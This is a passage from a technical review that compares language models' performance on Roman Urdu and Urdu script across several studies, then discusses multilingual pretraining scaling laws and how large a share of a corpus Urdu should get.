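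| Llama 3.2 1B, quantized | 18.85% | 18.83% | 19.82% | −0.99 | −1.06 |

With the direct prompt, every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored higher on Roman Urdu than on Urdu script. The small models add little to this evidence because two of the three quantized models, whose weights are stored less precisely to save memory, scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that many of their outputs contained no readable answer.

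GPT-5-Nano's lead of 1.61 points in Roman Urdu means that it answered about 123 more questions correctly. With two unrelated sets of 7,663 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.71 points, so the lead would be 2.3 standard errors. The questions are matched, however, so McNemar's test, which Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift use in *Unseen Harm* (2026) to compare models on the same posts, is more appropriate:

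$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of questions that the model gets right only in Roman Urdu and $c$ the number it gets right only in Urdu script. Their difference is 123, but the total scores aren't enough to calculate their sum. If the outcome differed between scripts on 10% of the questions, $b+c$ would be 766 and $z$ would be 4.4. At 20%, $z$ would be 3.1, and at 30% it would be 2.6. All of these exceed 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the lead.

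Gemini's script gap of 2.26 points in the other direction is also too large to be sampling noise, but it reversed with the step-by-step prompt. GPT-5-Nano's score in Urdu script fell by 2.75 points with that prompt, which is more than its script gap with the direct prompt. The standard error doesn't include the effects of the prompt, the translation or the Roman spelling, and Faheem and colleagues used only one version of each translation.

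Their translation method may also favour Roman Urdu. They kept English medical terms where the Urdu equivalent is unclear or unusual, such as "panic attack" instead of *ghabrahat ka hamla*. Urdu-speaking doctors do talk this way, but the Roman Urdu version keeps the English spelling used in medical textbooks, while the Urdu version spells these terms in Urdu letters. One Roman Urdu answer option reads "Protein synthesis ki roktham" ("inhibition of protein synthesis"), so a model that knows only the English term can guess most of the meaning.

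Faheem and colleagues measured the word overlap between the English and Roman Urdu questions with ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 1. The score ranged from 0.24 for the MMLU questions to 0.39 for those from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. If the English terms help, Roman Urdu's lead should be largest on BioASQ. Scoring the five sets separately would be an easy way to check.

The two Urdu versions could also differ in quality. The researchers checked 500 of the Roman Urdu questions by translating them back into English and found a good match with the originals, but they report no such check for the Urdu-script version. Errors in that version would make Urdu script look harder than it is.

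### Idioms

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* compares translation into English from both scripts, using 2,000 sentences that each contain an idiom, such as *oont ke munh mein zeera* ("a cumin seed in a camel's mouth"), which means an amount far too small for what is needed. GPT-5 converted the Urdu sentences to Latin letters, and three native speakers corrected the output to read like natural Roman Urdu. The content is the same in both scripts, and such idioms contain few English words that could help a model.

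The main measure is XCOMET, a trained model that scores translations. Higher scores are better. ChrF measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | XCOMET, Urdu script | XCOMET, Roman Urdu | ChrF, Urdu script | ChrF, Roman Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 42.1 | 36.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 26.3 | 28.4 |
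| Qwen 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.62 | 25.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 21.6 | 23.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 19.4 | 21.8 |
| NLLB 3.3B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 21.1 | 9.7 |

Nine of the ten systems had lower XCOMET scores on Roman Urdu than on Urdu script, and Mistral 7B scored the same on both. Part of this drop may come from the metric. XCOMET normally uses the source sentence as well as the translation, so if it handles Roman Urdu poorly, it may give the same English translation a lower score. ChrF uses only the English text, and three of the seven language models had slightly higher ChrF scores when translating from Roman Urdu. But ChrF is a cruder measure, because a good translation of an idiom can use quite different words from the reference.

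The researchers could check this by rescoring the translations from Roman Urdu with the Urdu-script sentence as the source. They had three native speakers rate 1,000 translations, half from each script, but used the ratings to test the automatic metrics rather than to compare the scripts. The average rating for each script would be better evidence than any of the metrics. Still, Gemini-3, the best system, translated Roman Urdu worse than Urdu script on every measure, so Roman Urdu probably was harder in this test.

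### Real health messages

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied a sample of 3,153 WhatsApp messages to an Indian non-profit that advises on pregnancy and newborn babies. The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Most people wrote in Latin letters, including 83% of those writing in Hindi. Annotators and eight models labelled each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The study scored the models by weighted F1, which balances false alarms against misses and averages over the three labels.

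The five strongest models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored on average 1 to 8 points lower on romanized messages than on messages in the native script. The loss was over 20 points for some combinations of model and language, and it was worst for Nepali. Human annotators, however, agreed with each other almost as often on romanized messages (87.1%) as on native-script messages (87.9%), in a sample that two people labelled independently.

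People who type in Latin letters may also ask about different things, so the researchers ran two further tests. In the first, they had GPT-4o translate 453 English prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, into all six languages in both scripts, so that the content was the same. Five models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanized prompts. However, GPT-4o may translate less accurately when it writes in Latin letters.

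In the second test, GPT-4o converted the real romanized messages into the native script, and then GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-80B classified them again. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, compared with 78.5 on messages that people had written in the native script. Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, compared with 78.2 on the native-script ones. The romanized messages therefore contained enough information to classify them. GPT-4o recovered this information when it converted the text, but used less of it when it classified the messages directly.

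Romanization mostly made the models more likely to call a case too vague to judge. The four best models did this for 25.2% of romanized non-emergencies, against 12.8% in the native script. The most dangerous mistake, calling an emergency a non-emergency, fell from 21.2% to 15.3%. A single score does not show that one error rose while the other fell.

Khullar and colleagues also examined whether the models had understood the messages they misclassified. They had GPT-5.1 judge whether the reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote before each wrong answer showed adequate understanding. In the HealthBench test, the reasoning met this standard for 92% of the romanized Hindi prompts that Qwen3-32B got wrong, but for only 31% of the Telugu ones. Among prompts judged to be understood in both scripts, scores were still almost four points lower for romanized text. These figures depend on GPT-5.1's judgements,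 and Qwen3-32B's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answers.

None of these languages uses the Urdu script, so the results can't be applied directly to Urdu. Hindi is probably the best guide to how well models handle Roman Urdu, because Hindi and Urdu look much alike in Latin letters. But models may do worse on Urdu script than on Devanagari, because they are trained on much less text in Urdu script. In that case, the gap between scripts would be smaller for Urdu than for Hindi, even if models handled both romanized languages equally well.

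### Detecting offensive language

Maab, Haider and Yamagishi (2026), in *Prompt-driven Detection of Offensive Urdu Language using Large Language Models*, tested models on two collections of Roman Urdu posts and one in Urdu script. The table shows accuracy with English instructions and no solved examples. A model that guessed would be right about half the time.

| Model | Roman Urdu tweets | Roman Urdu YouTube comments | Urdu-script posts |
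|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.4% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.4% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

The three larger models' scores differ more between the two Roman Urdu collections than between the YouTube comments and the Urdu-script posts. Each collection contains different texts, so a small gap between scripts could come from how obvious the insults are rather than from the script. Llama 3 8B did much worse on Urdu script, but its accuracy there rose to 69.1% when it was given four solved examples, so it could evidently read the posts.

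Maab and colleagues also gave the models the same Roman Urdu tweets with instructions in each language. GPT-4 scored 91.4% with English instructions, 88.8% with Urdu ones and 84.5% with Roman Urdu ones. When it had to choose among five categories, it scored higher with Roman Urdu instructions (68.3%) than with Urdu ones (63.3%). These tests measure how well a model follows instructions in a script rather than how well it reads posts in that script.

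The wording of the labels may have affected the Roman Urdu result. The researchers found no natural Urdu opposite of "abusive", so they used *ikhlaqi* ("ethical") and *khair ikhlaqi*, intended to mean "unethical". The Urdu prefix for "un-" is usually spelled *ghair* in Latin letters, and *khair* is a different word meaning "good" or "well-being", so a model could easily have misread the label.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues instead had five models label Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then label English translations of the same posts. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed, depending on the model. The labels changed least on the Roman Urdu and code-mixed collections, but the researchers call this only suggestive because each collection contains different texts. A model can also give a post and its translation the same wrong label.

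### Writing in Latin letters

The tests so far mostly measure reading. A model that understands Roman Urdu may still write it badly, and the usual automatic scores can miss this. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, asked four models to rewrite 142 English questions and answers in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. They scored the results with BGE-M3, which converts texts into vectors to measure how similar their meanings are.

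Qwen3.5-35B sometimes returned the English answer unchanged. These copies scored a perfect 1.000 because they matched the English original, while the model's actual romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. Gemini 2.5 Flash left native-script characters in 24 of its 142 Telugu responses and 8 of its Hindi ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had no such failures in Hindi.

Native speakers rated GPT-5.5 at 10.73 out of 12 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 9.30, mainly because GPT-5.5 sounded more natural, but the models' average BGE-M3 scores were nearly the same, at 0.790 and 0.786. Sharma and colleagues say the metric underestimates the gap 357-fold, but the two scales can't be compared in that way. The ratings also cover only 72 responses, which the researchers chose partly because they looked like failures, and each language had only one rater. The experiment has no native-script responses for comparison, so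 it doesn't show whether writing in Latin letters is harder. The results do show that a test of written Roman Urdu needs human readers and a program that checks for the wrong script.

### Evidence from inside the models

Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, found similar internal concepts for words in native script and in Latin letters. They used the logit lens to read the models' earlier layers. When Llama 2 7B translated "door" from French into Hindi, pieces of *darwaza* in Latin letters appeared in layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari word did. The pattern appeared in six of seven languages, all but Chinese. A smaller check also found it in Arabic, whose script is the closest to Urdu's of those they examined.

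They then copied hidden states from one prompt into another. For example, one prompt asks the model to translate "elephant" from Hindi into Italian, and the other asks it to translate "sun" from Malayalam into Italian. If the copied state represents the concept of an elephant, the model should answer the second prompt with the Italian word for elephant. This worked almost equally well whether the Hindi word was in Devanagari or Latin letters. The KL divergence between the resulting probabilities, which measures how far two distributions differ, was below 0.01, where 0 means that they are identical.

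The experiment used common single words and a consistent automatic romanization, so it gives little information about long, carelessly typed messages. Saji and colleagues conclude that models understand romanized text about as well as native script, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. They did not test Urdu.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to find the opposite. They identified the internal units that respond mainly to one language, then repeated the search with the same sentences in Latin letters. The two sets of units overlapped little. In Llama 3 8B, the overlap was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and romanized text shared almost no units with English.

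Both results can be right, because a model could use separate units to read each script and still arrive at the same concept. Verma and colleagues looked for language-specific units, which are likely to include units for letters and spelling, while Saji and colleagues tested whether a word's meaning carries over from one script to the other.

Verma and colleagues also measured translation into English from both scripts. They used BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of a translation match those of a reference translation in meaning, so higher scores are better.

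| Model | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, romanized | Urdu, Urdu script | Urdu, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Urdu script scored far higher than romanized Urdu here, but the romanized text came from a general-purpose program that converted the script letter by letter. Urdu script leaves out most short vowels, so *kitab* ("book") would come out as something like *ktab*. Devanagari writes the vowels, so the same program produces fairly readable romanized Hindi. This probably explains why romanized Urdu scored so much lower than romanized Hindi, although people type the two in much the same way. The Urdu figures are therefore weak evidence of how models handle the Roman Urdu that people actually write.

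### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why Roman Urdu might be harder. The experiments isolate some of them better than others.

**Variable spelling.** A model may misread spellings it has rarely seen. If it misreads one word in 20, a ten-word sentence has about a 40% chance of containing at least one misreading ($1-0.95^{10}$). The idiom study hardly tests the effect of variable spelling, because its Roman sentences contain only 7% more distinct words than the Urdu ones (3,254 against 3,033), so most words must be spelled only one way.

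Khullar and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B failed to understand the text in about 10 of its 122 errors on Hindi prompts romanized by GPT-4o, compared with about 64 of 234 errors on real messages. This share was higher for real messages in all six languages, but real messages also differ in content and style. Verma and colleagues changed only the spelling when they compared romanized text with and without accents, and even this activated largely different units. They didn't measure the effect on accuracy, so none of these experiments shows how much variable spelling alone reduces it.

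Models may do worse on Roman Urdu because they saw too little of it in training. NLLB, Meta's translation system, learned Urdu from text in Urdu script, and its ChrF score fell by more than half on romanized idioms. In Verma and colleagues' tests, larger models lose less, and romanized Hindi, which is common online, usually does better than romanized Telugu or Kannada. These patterns fit the explanation but don't confirm it, since model size and language vary along with the amount of training text. Isolating the effect would require training two copies of a model that differ only in how much Roman Urdu they see.

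**Confusion with English or Hindi.** Some Roman Urdu words are spelled like unrelated English words. In *woh school main the* ("they were at school"), *main* means "in" and *the* means "were", but a tokenizer gives them the same tokens as the English words. Verma and colleagues found almost no overlap between the units for romanized text and those for English, which is weak evidence that models don't treat such text as English. Confusion with romanized Hindi probably does little harm to a model's comprehension, because the two languages share everyday vocabulary. It could matter more if the model replies in Devanagari, which many Urdu speakers can't read. None of the studies measured how often this happens to people writing in Roman Urdu.

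Code-mixing with English could make Roman Urdu easier for models, because the English words keep their usual spelling. This is a plausible reason why Roman Urdu did well in U-MIRAGE and badly in the idiom study, but neither study tested this by varying only the amount of English.

Informal style could also explain some of the loss, since people who type in Latin letters tend to abbreviate and leave things out. One Hindi message in Khullar and colleagues' data reads "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", which asks what one should and shouldn't do in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o called it too vague to judge, although it labelled a similar question in Marathi script correctly. The HealthBench comparison removes most of this difference in style but still shows a loss of 5.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 3 points on both the real messages and the translated prompts,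 so informal style seems to have added little to its loss.

### A fair test

A fair test of Roman Urdu would start with questions written in Urdu, such as a sample from UrduMMLU. Someone could read each question aloud while several Urdu speakers type it as they would in a message to a friend, so that they choose their own spellings but keep the same words. At least three people should type each question in Latin letters, and others should type it in Urdu script so that both versions contain ordinary typing mistakes.

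The test could isolate the effect of English terms by including two versions of each question that contains technical terms, one with English terms and one with Urdu terms, each in both scripts. If Roman Urdu leads only in the version with English terms, those terms explain the lead. A program could also make a copy of the Roman Urdu questions that replaces every word with its most common spelling. This copy would differ from the typed versions only in spelling, so comparing them would show how much variable spelling lowers scores.

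The instructions and answer letters should be identical for both scripts, and the invalid-output rate should accompany every score. With $R$ typed versions of each of $n$ questions, the script gap is

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} v_{ir}\right)$$

where $u_i$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly in Urdu script and 0 otherwise, and $v_{ir}$ is the same for the $r$-th Roman version. The standard error should come from the variation between questions. Treating every typed version as a separate question would make the result look more precise than it is.

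The number of questions depends on how small a gap the test has to detect. For one Roman version per question, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% level requires about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where $d$ is the share of questions whose outcome differs between the scripts. If $d$ is 20%, a gap of five points needs about 630 questions and a gap of two points needs about 3,900. Several typed versions of each question would reduce these numbers somewhat.

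Native speakers should answer a sample of the Roman Urdu questions too. Some romanized sentences are ambiguous even to them, and a model shouldn't lose points for failing to guess what the writer meant.

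## Setting the share of each language in pretraining

If Urdu gets the same share of a pretraining corpus as it has in Common Crawl, about 0.03%, a corpus of a trillion tokens contains 300 million Urdu tokens. A larger share gives the model more Urdu to learn from but leaves less room for other text, which might also have helped with Urdu. Training a full-size model for every candidate mix would cost far too much, so researchers train many small models and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss of larger ones.

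### The ordinary scaling law

The best-known scaling law is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become, since nobody can predict every next word of a text. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

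Each doubling of the data shrinks the data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, by the same fraction. With $\beta = 0.43$, one of the values fitted for Hindi, that fraction is 26%. Going from 0.3 to 0.6 billion tokens therefore lowers the loss much more than going from 300 to 600 billion, because the data term is much larger at 0.3 billion. This is the basic argument for giving a scarce language more than its natural share.

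The Chinchilla law assumes a single kind of data, and two simple ways of applying it to a mixed corpus are implausible. If $D$ counts only the Urdu tokens, English text is worthless for learning Urdu. If it counts all tokens, an English token is as useful as an Urdu one.

### Counting tokens from other languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, count a token in another language as a fraction of a token in the target language. Their law keeps the Chinchilla form but replaces $D$ with an effective amount of data:

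$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t;U_t) + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} \tau_i\, S(D_i;U_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}};U_{\text{other}})$$

$D_t$ is the number of target-language tokens the model sees in training, and $U_t$ is the number of unique tokens available in that language. $\mathcal{K}$ is a set of up to three other languages, each with its own transfer weight $\tau_i$. Longpre and colleagues chose the three that appeared most often beside the target language in their training mixes, which worked better than choosing the ones they expected to help most. All remaining languages share the weight $\tau_{\text{other}}$. If $\tau$ is 0.01 for English, 100 English tokens count as one Urdu token.

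The function $S$ reduces the value of text that the model has already seen:

$$S(D;U) = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } D \le U\\[4pt] U\left[1+\dfrac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right] & \text{if } D > U\end{cases}$$

Every token counts in full during the first pass over a text. Each later pass adds less than the one before, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the gain shrinks. With $\lambda = 0.3$ (an illustrative value), ten passes are worth about 4.1 times the text's length in fresh text, and further passes cannot raise this above about 4.3.

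The evidence comes from 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The text came from MADLAD-400, a web corpus in more than 400 languages, and the tests covered 48 languages. Most of the runs used only one or two languages.

*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues) proposed an earlier law, which assumes that the loss in a language family depends only on that family's share of the corpus. The table uses $R^2$ to compare how well the laws predicted runs that were not used to fit them. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The figures are averages over eight languages, including Hindi but not Urdu.

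| Law | Random runs | Larger models | Unseen language mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| He and colleagues | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target language only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, with all other languages as one group | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, with separate weights for three languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Counting the other languages at all made the biggest difference. Distinguishing between them mattered mainly for predicting results for new mixes, which someone choosing a mix needs to do.

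Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the family assumption in *ShapleyLaw*. They kept Chinese at 5% of a corpus and varied the proportions of Spanish and Japanese in the rest. Neither language belongs to the Chinese family, so under that assumption the loss on Chinese should have stayed the same. It changed, and Japanese, which shares many words and characters with Chinese, helped much more than Spanish.

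### Transfer scores for Hindi and Urdu

Longpre and colleagues also measured how much pairs of languages help each other. They trained one model on the target language alone and another on equal amounts of the target language and a second language, and compared how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss on the target language:

$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{2d - d_{\text{bi}}}{d}$$

Here $d$ is 42 billion tokens, the amount the single-language model was trained on, and $d_{\text{bi}}$ is the total the two-language model needed. If the second language neither helps nor hurts, the two-language model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is +0.5.

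The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. On the formula's scale, training on an average same-script pair took about 12% more target-language text than training on the target language alone, and training on an average pair with different scripts took about 20% more. Sharing a language family also helped, but less. These findings favor different languages for Urdu, since Persian and Arabic are close to it in script and Hindi is close in grammar and vocabulary. A language can also help most without sharing a script. Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in a short summary also titled *ATLAS*, name Hebrew as the main helper for Arabic, which is written in a different script.

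English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 target languages, more than any other language. Longpre and Ebrahimi attribute this to the quality, variety and quantity of English web text.

Longpre and colleagues report that Urdu and Pashto have strongly negative transfer with every other language they considered. If so, English and Hindi would both hinder learning Urdu. The evidence is weak because no run paired Urdu with another language. The direct measurements cover ten languages, including Hindi. For all others, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the scores from experiments in which they trained a finished multilingual model further on one language.

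That statistical model uses four inputs for each language pair. One measures how much training on the other language changes the loss on the target, but the researchers rescaled it separately for each target language so that it averages zero, which means it can't make all of Urdu's scores negative. The low scores must come mostly from the input that measures how much a model gains from more text in the target language itself, and a model trained on little Urdu gains a lot from more. The scores may therefore reflect Urdu's scarcity rather than interference from other languages.

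The comparison is also artificial for a scarce language. Longpre and colleagues' standard multilingual mix limits how often it repeats small languages, and it gives Urdu 0.82% of tokens and Swahili 0.72%. MADLAD-400 has 770 million Swahili tokens, so going by these shares, it probably has about 0.9 billion Urdu tokens. Training on 42 billion tokens of Urdu alone would require repeating the same text nearly 50 times. The practical alternative to mixing Urdu with English is training on an Urdu corpus of a few billion tokens.

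Mozilla Data Collective's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026) gives scores for choosing companion languages, which for Hindi come partly from direct measurement. It lists target languages in rows and source languages in columns. Across all pairs, how much language A helps B barely predicts how much B helps A.

### The cost of adding languages

Researchers use the phrase "curse of multilinguality" for the loss of quality that can follow when a model of fixed size has to learn more languages. Longpre and colleagues measured it by training on 12 mixes of 4 to 50 languages, with an equal share for each language, and fitting

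$$L = L_\infty + B\,K^{\psi} D_t^{-\beta} + A\,K^{\phi} N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $D_t$ is the number of tokens in each language and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains with unlimited model size and data. The exponent $\phi$ was 0.11, so the same number of parameters is less effective when the model trains on more languages. The exponent $\psi$ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own as languages are added. Going from 1 language to 50 makes the model-size term 54% larger ($50^{0.11} = 1.54$) and the data term 14% smaller, if every language keeps the same number of tokens.

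The curse is therefore mild, and a larger model can compensate for it. By this law, a developer who doubles the number of languages can keep the loss unchanged with 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as many tokens in total, or 83% as much text per language as before. Adding Urdu to a model that already covers 50 languages would barely reduce its performance in the others.

Only one of the 12 mixes, the one with 50 languages, includes Urdu. Equal shares are also far from normal practice, so the fit doesn't describe what happens to Urdu in a corpus that is two thirds English.

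### Very small shares

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, describe transfer differently. They define a language's effective share $\tilde r_i$ by asking how many tokens a model trained only on language $i$ would need to reach the same loss, and dividing that number by the size of the mixed corpus. They then fit

$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \Big(\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{j\to i}(D)\, r_j\Big)\left(1-e^{-\eta_i r_i}\right)$$

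where $r_i$ is the actual share, $\alpha_{j\to i}$ is the strength of transfer from language $j$, and $\eta_i$ sets how quickly the benefit levels off as the language's own share grows.

They based the formula on more than 300 runs with mixes of two, three and five languages and 5 to 100 billion tokens, and also tested it on 16 languages. The models had 1.2 billion parameters. In two-language mixes, the formula matched the measured loss at shares from 0.01 to 0.99. Fitted on runs of up to 100 billion tokens, it predicted the loss at a trillion tokens well, with $R^2$ between 0.94 and 0.96. Below about 25 billion tokens the predictions were poor, because transfer between languages was still unstable. Transfer weakened as the corpus grew, which Longpre and colleagues also found, so a small experiment will tend to overestimate how much English helps Urdu in a large one.

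The two formulas differ sharply when a language's share is tiny. In ATLAS, English adds to Urdu's effective data even if the corpus contains no Urdu. In Guo and colleagues' formula, the factor $1-e^{-\eta_i r_i}$ is zero when the share is zero and roughly $\eta_i r_i$ when the share is small, so English multiplies the effect of each Urdu token instead of adding a fixed amount. If this second formula is right, the first Urdu tokens help far more than their number suggests, because they let the model use what it learned from English.

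None of the studies shows which formula holds for Urdu. Guo and colleagues tested no share below 1%, which is about 33 times Urdu's share of Common Crawl. In their random mixes, Cao and colleagues excluded runs where any language had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, because training became unstable. At a share of 0.03%, Urdu would reach that amount only in a corpus of 5 trillion tokens.

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studies models that use only some of their parameters for each token. It fitted a scaling law that accounts for repeated text and, without refitting, predicted the loss on two new 12-language mixes with a typical error of 0.026, against 0.102 for the best of four existing laws. The models had only 190 million active parameters and were trained on at most 16 billion tokens, which is in the range where Guo and colleagues found transfer unstable.

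### An example with Urdu

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and is choosing between Urdu's natural share of 0.03% and a share of 0.5%. The model would see 0.3 billion Urdu tokens in one case and 5 billion in the other. No published fit exists for Urdu, so this example borrows Longpre and colleagues' law for Hindi with a multilingual vocabulary:

$$L = 0.63 + \frac{e^{6.99}}{N^{0.43}} + \frac{e^{8.69}}{D_{\text{eff}}^{0.43}}$$

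With 2 billion parameters, the model-size term is 0.11, so the loss can't fall below 0.74 however much data the model is trained on. The table shows the prediction under four assumptions about transfer. The transfer values are invented because there are no fitted values for Urdu. In the last row, the combined contribution of English and the other languages, $\sum_j \alpha_{j\to i} r_j$, is 0.2, and $\eta$ is 20.

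| Assumption about other languages | Effective Urdu tokens at 0.03% | Effective Urdu tokens at 0.5% | Loss at 0.03% | Loss at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't help | 0.3 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.08 | 1.14 |
| ATLAS form, 1,000 tokens worth one Urdu token | 1.3 billion | 6.0 billion | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| ATLAS form, 200 tokens worth one Urdu token | 5.3 billion | 10.0 billion | 1.13 | 1.04 |
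| Guo and colleagues' form | 1.5 billion | 24.0 billion | 1.41 | 0.94 |

The larger share lowers the loss in every row, by between 0.09 and 0.94. If 200 tokens of other text are worth one Urdu token, the rest of the corpus already supplies most of the effective Urdu data, and raising the share lowers the loss only a little. If transfer instead multiplies the value of Urdu text, adding more Urdu still lowers the loss substantially. A developer could find out which case applies by training a few small models, each on at least 25 billion tokens, with Urdu shares between 0.03% and 1%.

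If English makes up 67% of the corpus and the 4.7 billion tokens come out of its share, Longpre and colleagues' English scaling law predicts that the English loss rises by less than 0.0001. The rise is so small because 4.7 billion tokens are a small fraction of English's 670 billion, though they are many times Urdu's 0.3 billion.

The example also assumes that Urdu scales as Hindi does, which may not be true. The fitted law for Hindi depends on the kind of training, with exponents of 0.39, 0.43 and 0.18 in three settings. The example treats all the Urdu text as new to the model, which is roughly true at 0.5%, since Naqvi and colleagues collected 5 to 6 billion tokens. The share depends on the tokenizer too. Naqvi and colleagues estimate that a gigabyte of Urdu takes 180 million tokens with their Urdu tokenizer but 504 million with Llama 3.2's, so the same text would fill nearly three times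 as large a share of a Llama corpus without teaching the model more.

### Repeating scarce text

Once a corpus contains all the Urdu that a developer can find, a larger share means showing the model the same text again. The number of repetitions is

$$r = \frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

where $h$ is the share, $D_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tokens in the whole training run and $D_{\text{target}}$ is the number of different target-language tokens. With 5.5 billion Urdu tokens and a run of a trillion, a share of 0.55% shows the model each token once. A share of 0.03% leaves about 95% of the available Urdu unused, so at that share the developer's choice limits the model, not the supply of text.

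In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied how much a scarce language's data can usefully be repeated in pretraining. The researchers, most of them at Apple, did more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they treated German as the scarce language, limited it to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, and mixed it with unlimited English. They repeated some of the experiments with French and Swahili.

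A widely used rule, from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, is that a model can train on the same corpus about four times before repetition starts to lose much of its value. Sedova and colleagues found that in a mixed corpus of English and scarcer German text, the best number of repetitions for the German rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. They attribute this to the English text always being new, which keeps the model from memorizing the German. Beyond the best number of repetitions, the loss on unseen German text began to rise.

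With 50 million German tokens, the share that produces this many repetitions was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters, because the larger model trained on about five times as many tokens in total. Larger models started to overfit sooner but still reached a lower loss at every training length.

Repeating 5.5 billion Urdu tokens 15 to 20 times in a trillion-token run would require an Urdu share of 8% to 11%. The right share is probably lower, because larger sets of scarce text need fewer repetitions. In an experiment with Wikipedia and scientific papers as the scarce text, the best number of repetitions was about 30 for the smallest sets and below 7 for the largest. Seven repetitions of the Urdu text would require a share of about 4%. The scaling law that Sedova and colleagues fitted to their runs can be used to choose a share for a given budget, but the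 resulting choices wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mix. Ignoring repetition wasted 88%.

### Why a mostly English corpus can win

The same reasoning explains how English can be the best use of the next token for a model meant to serve Urdu speakers. In the ATLAS formula, one more token of new English text is worth $\tau$ Urdu tokens. One more token of Urdu that the model has already seen $r$ times is worth $e^{-\lambda(r-1)}$. English is the better choice once

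$$r > 1 + \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{\lambda}$$

With $\tau = 0.005$ and the illustrative $\lambda = 0.3$, that happens after about 19 repetitions. It happens sooner if English transfers well or if repeated text loses its value quickly. Overfitting, which the formula leaves out, would also make it happen sooner.

ShapleyLaw produced the most striking result in favour of English. Cao and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among the players. Here the players are languages, and the gain is how much training lowers the loss on a target language. A language's Shapley value is its average contribution when it joins every possible group of the other languages. Their law multiplies the Chinchilla loss by a factor that depends on the mix:

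$$L_j = \left(E_j+\frac{A_j}{N^{\alpha_j}}+\frac{B_j}{D^{\beta_j}}\right)\Theta_j^{-\gamma_j}, \qquad \Theta_j=\sum_i p_i\,\phi_{i,j}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of language $i$, and $\gamma_j$ is a fitted constant. The term $\phi_{i,j}$ is the contribution of language $i$ to language $j$, scaled so that the largest contributor gets 1. The ten languages were English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Finnish, Croatian and Malay. The training runs used 100 billion tokens.

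Cao and colleagues then connected loss with accuracy. For three multilingual tests, they fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,e^{-\ell} + b$$

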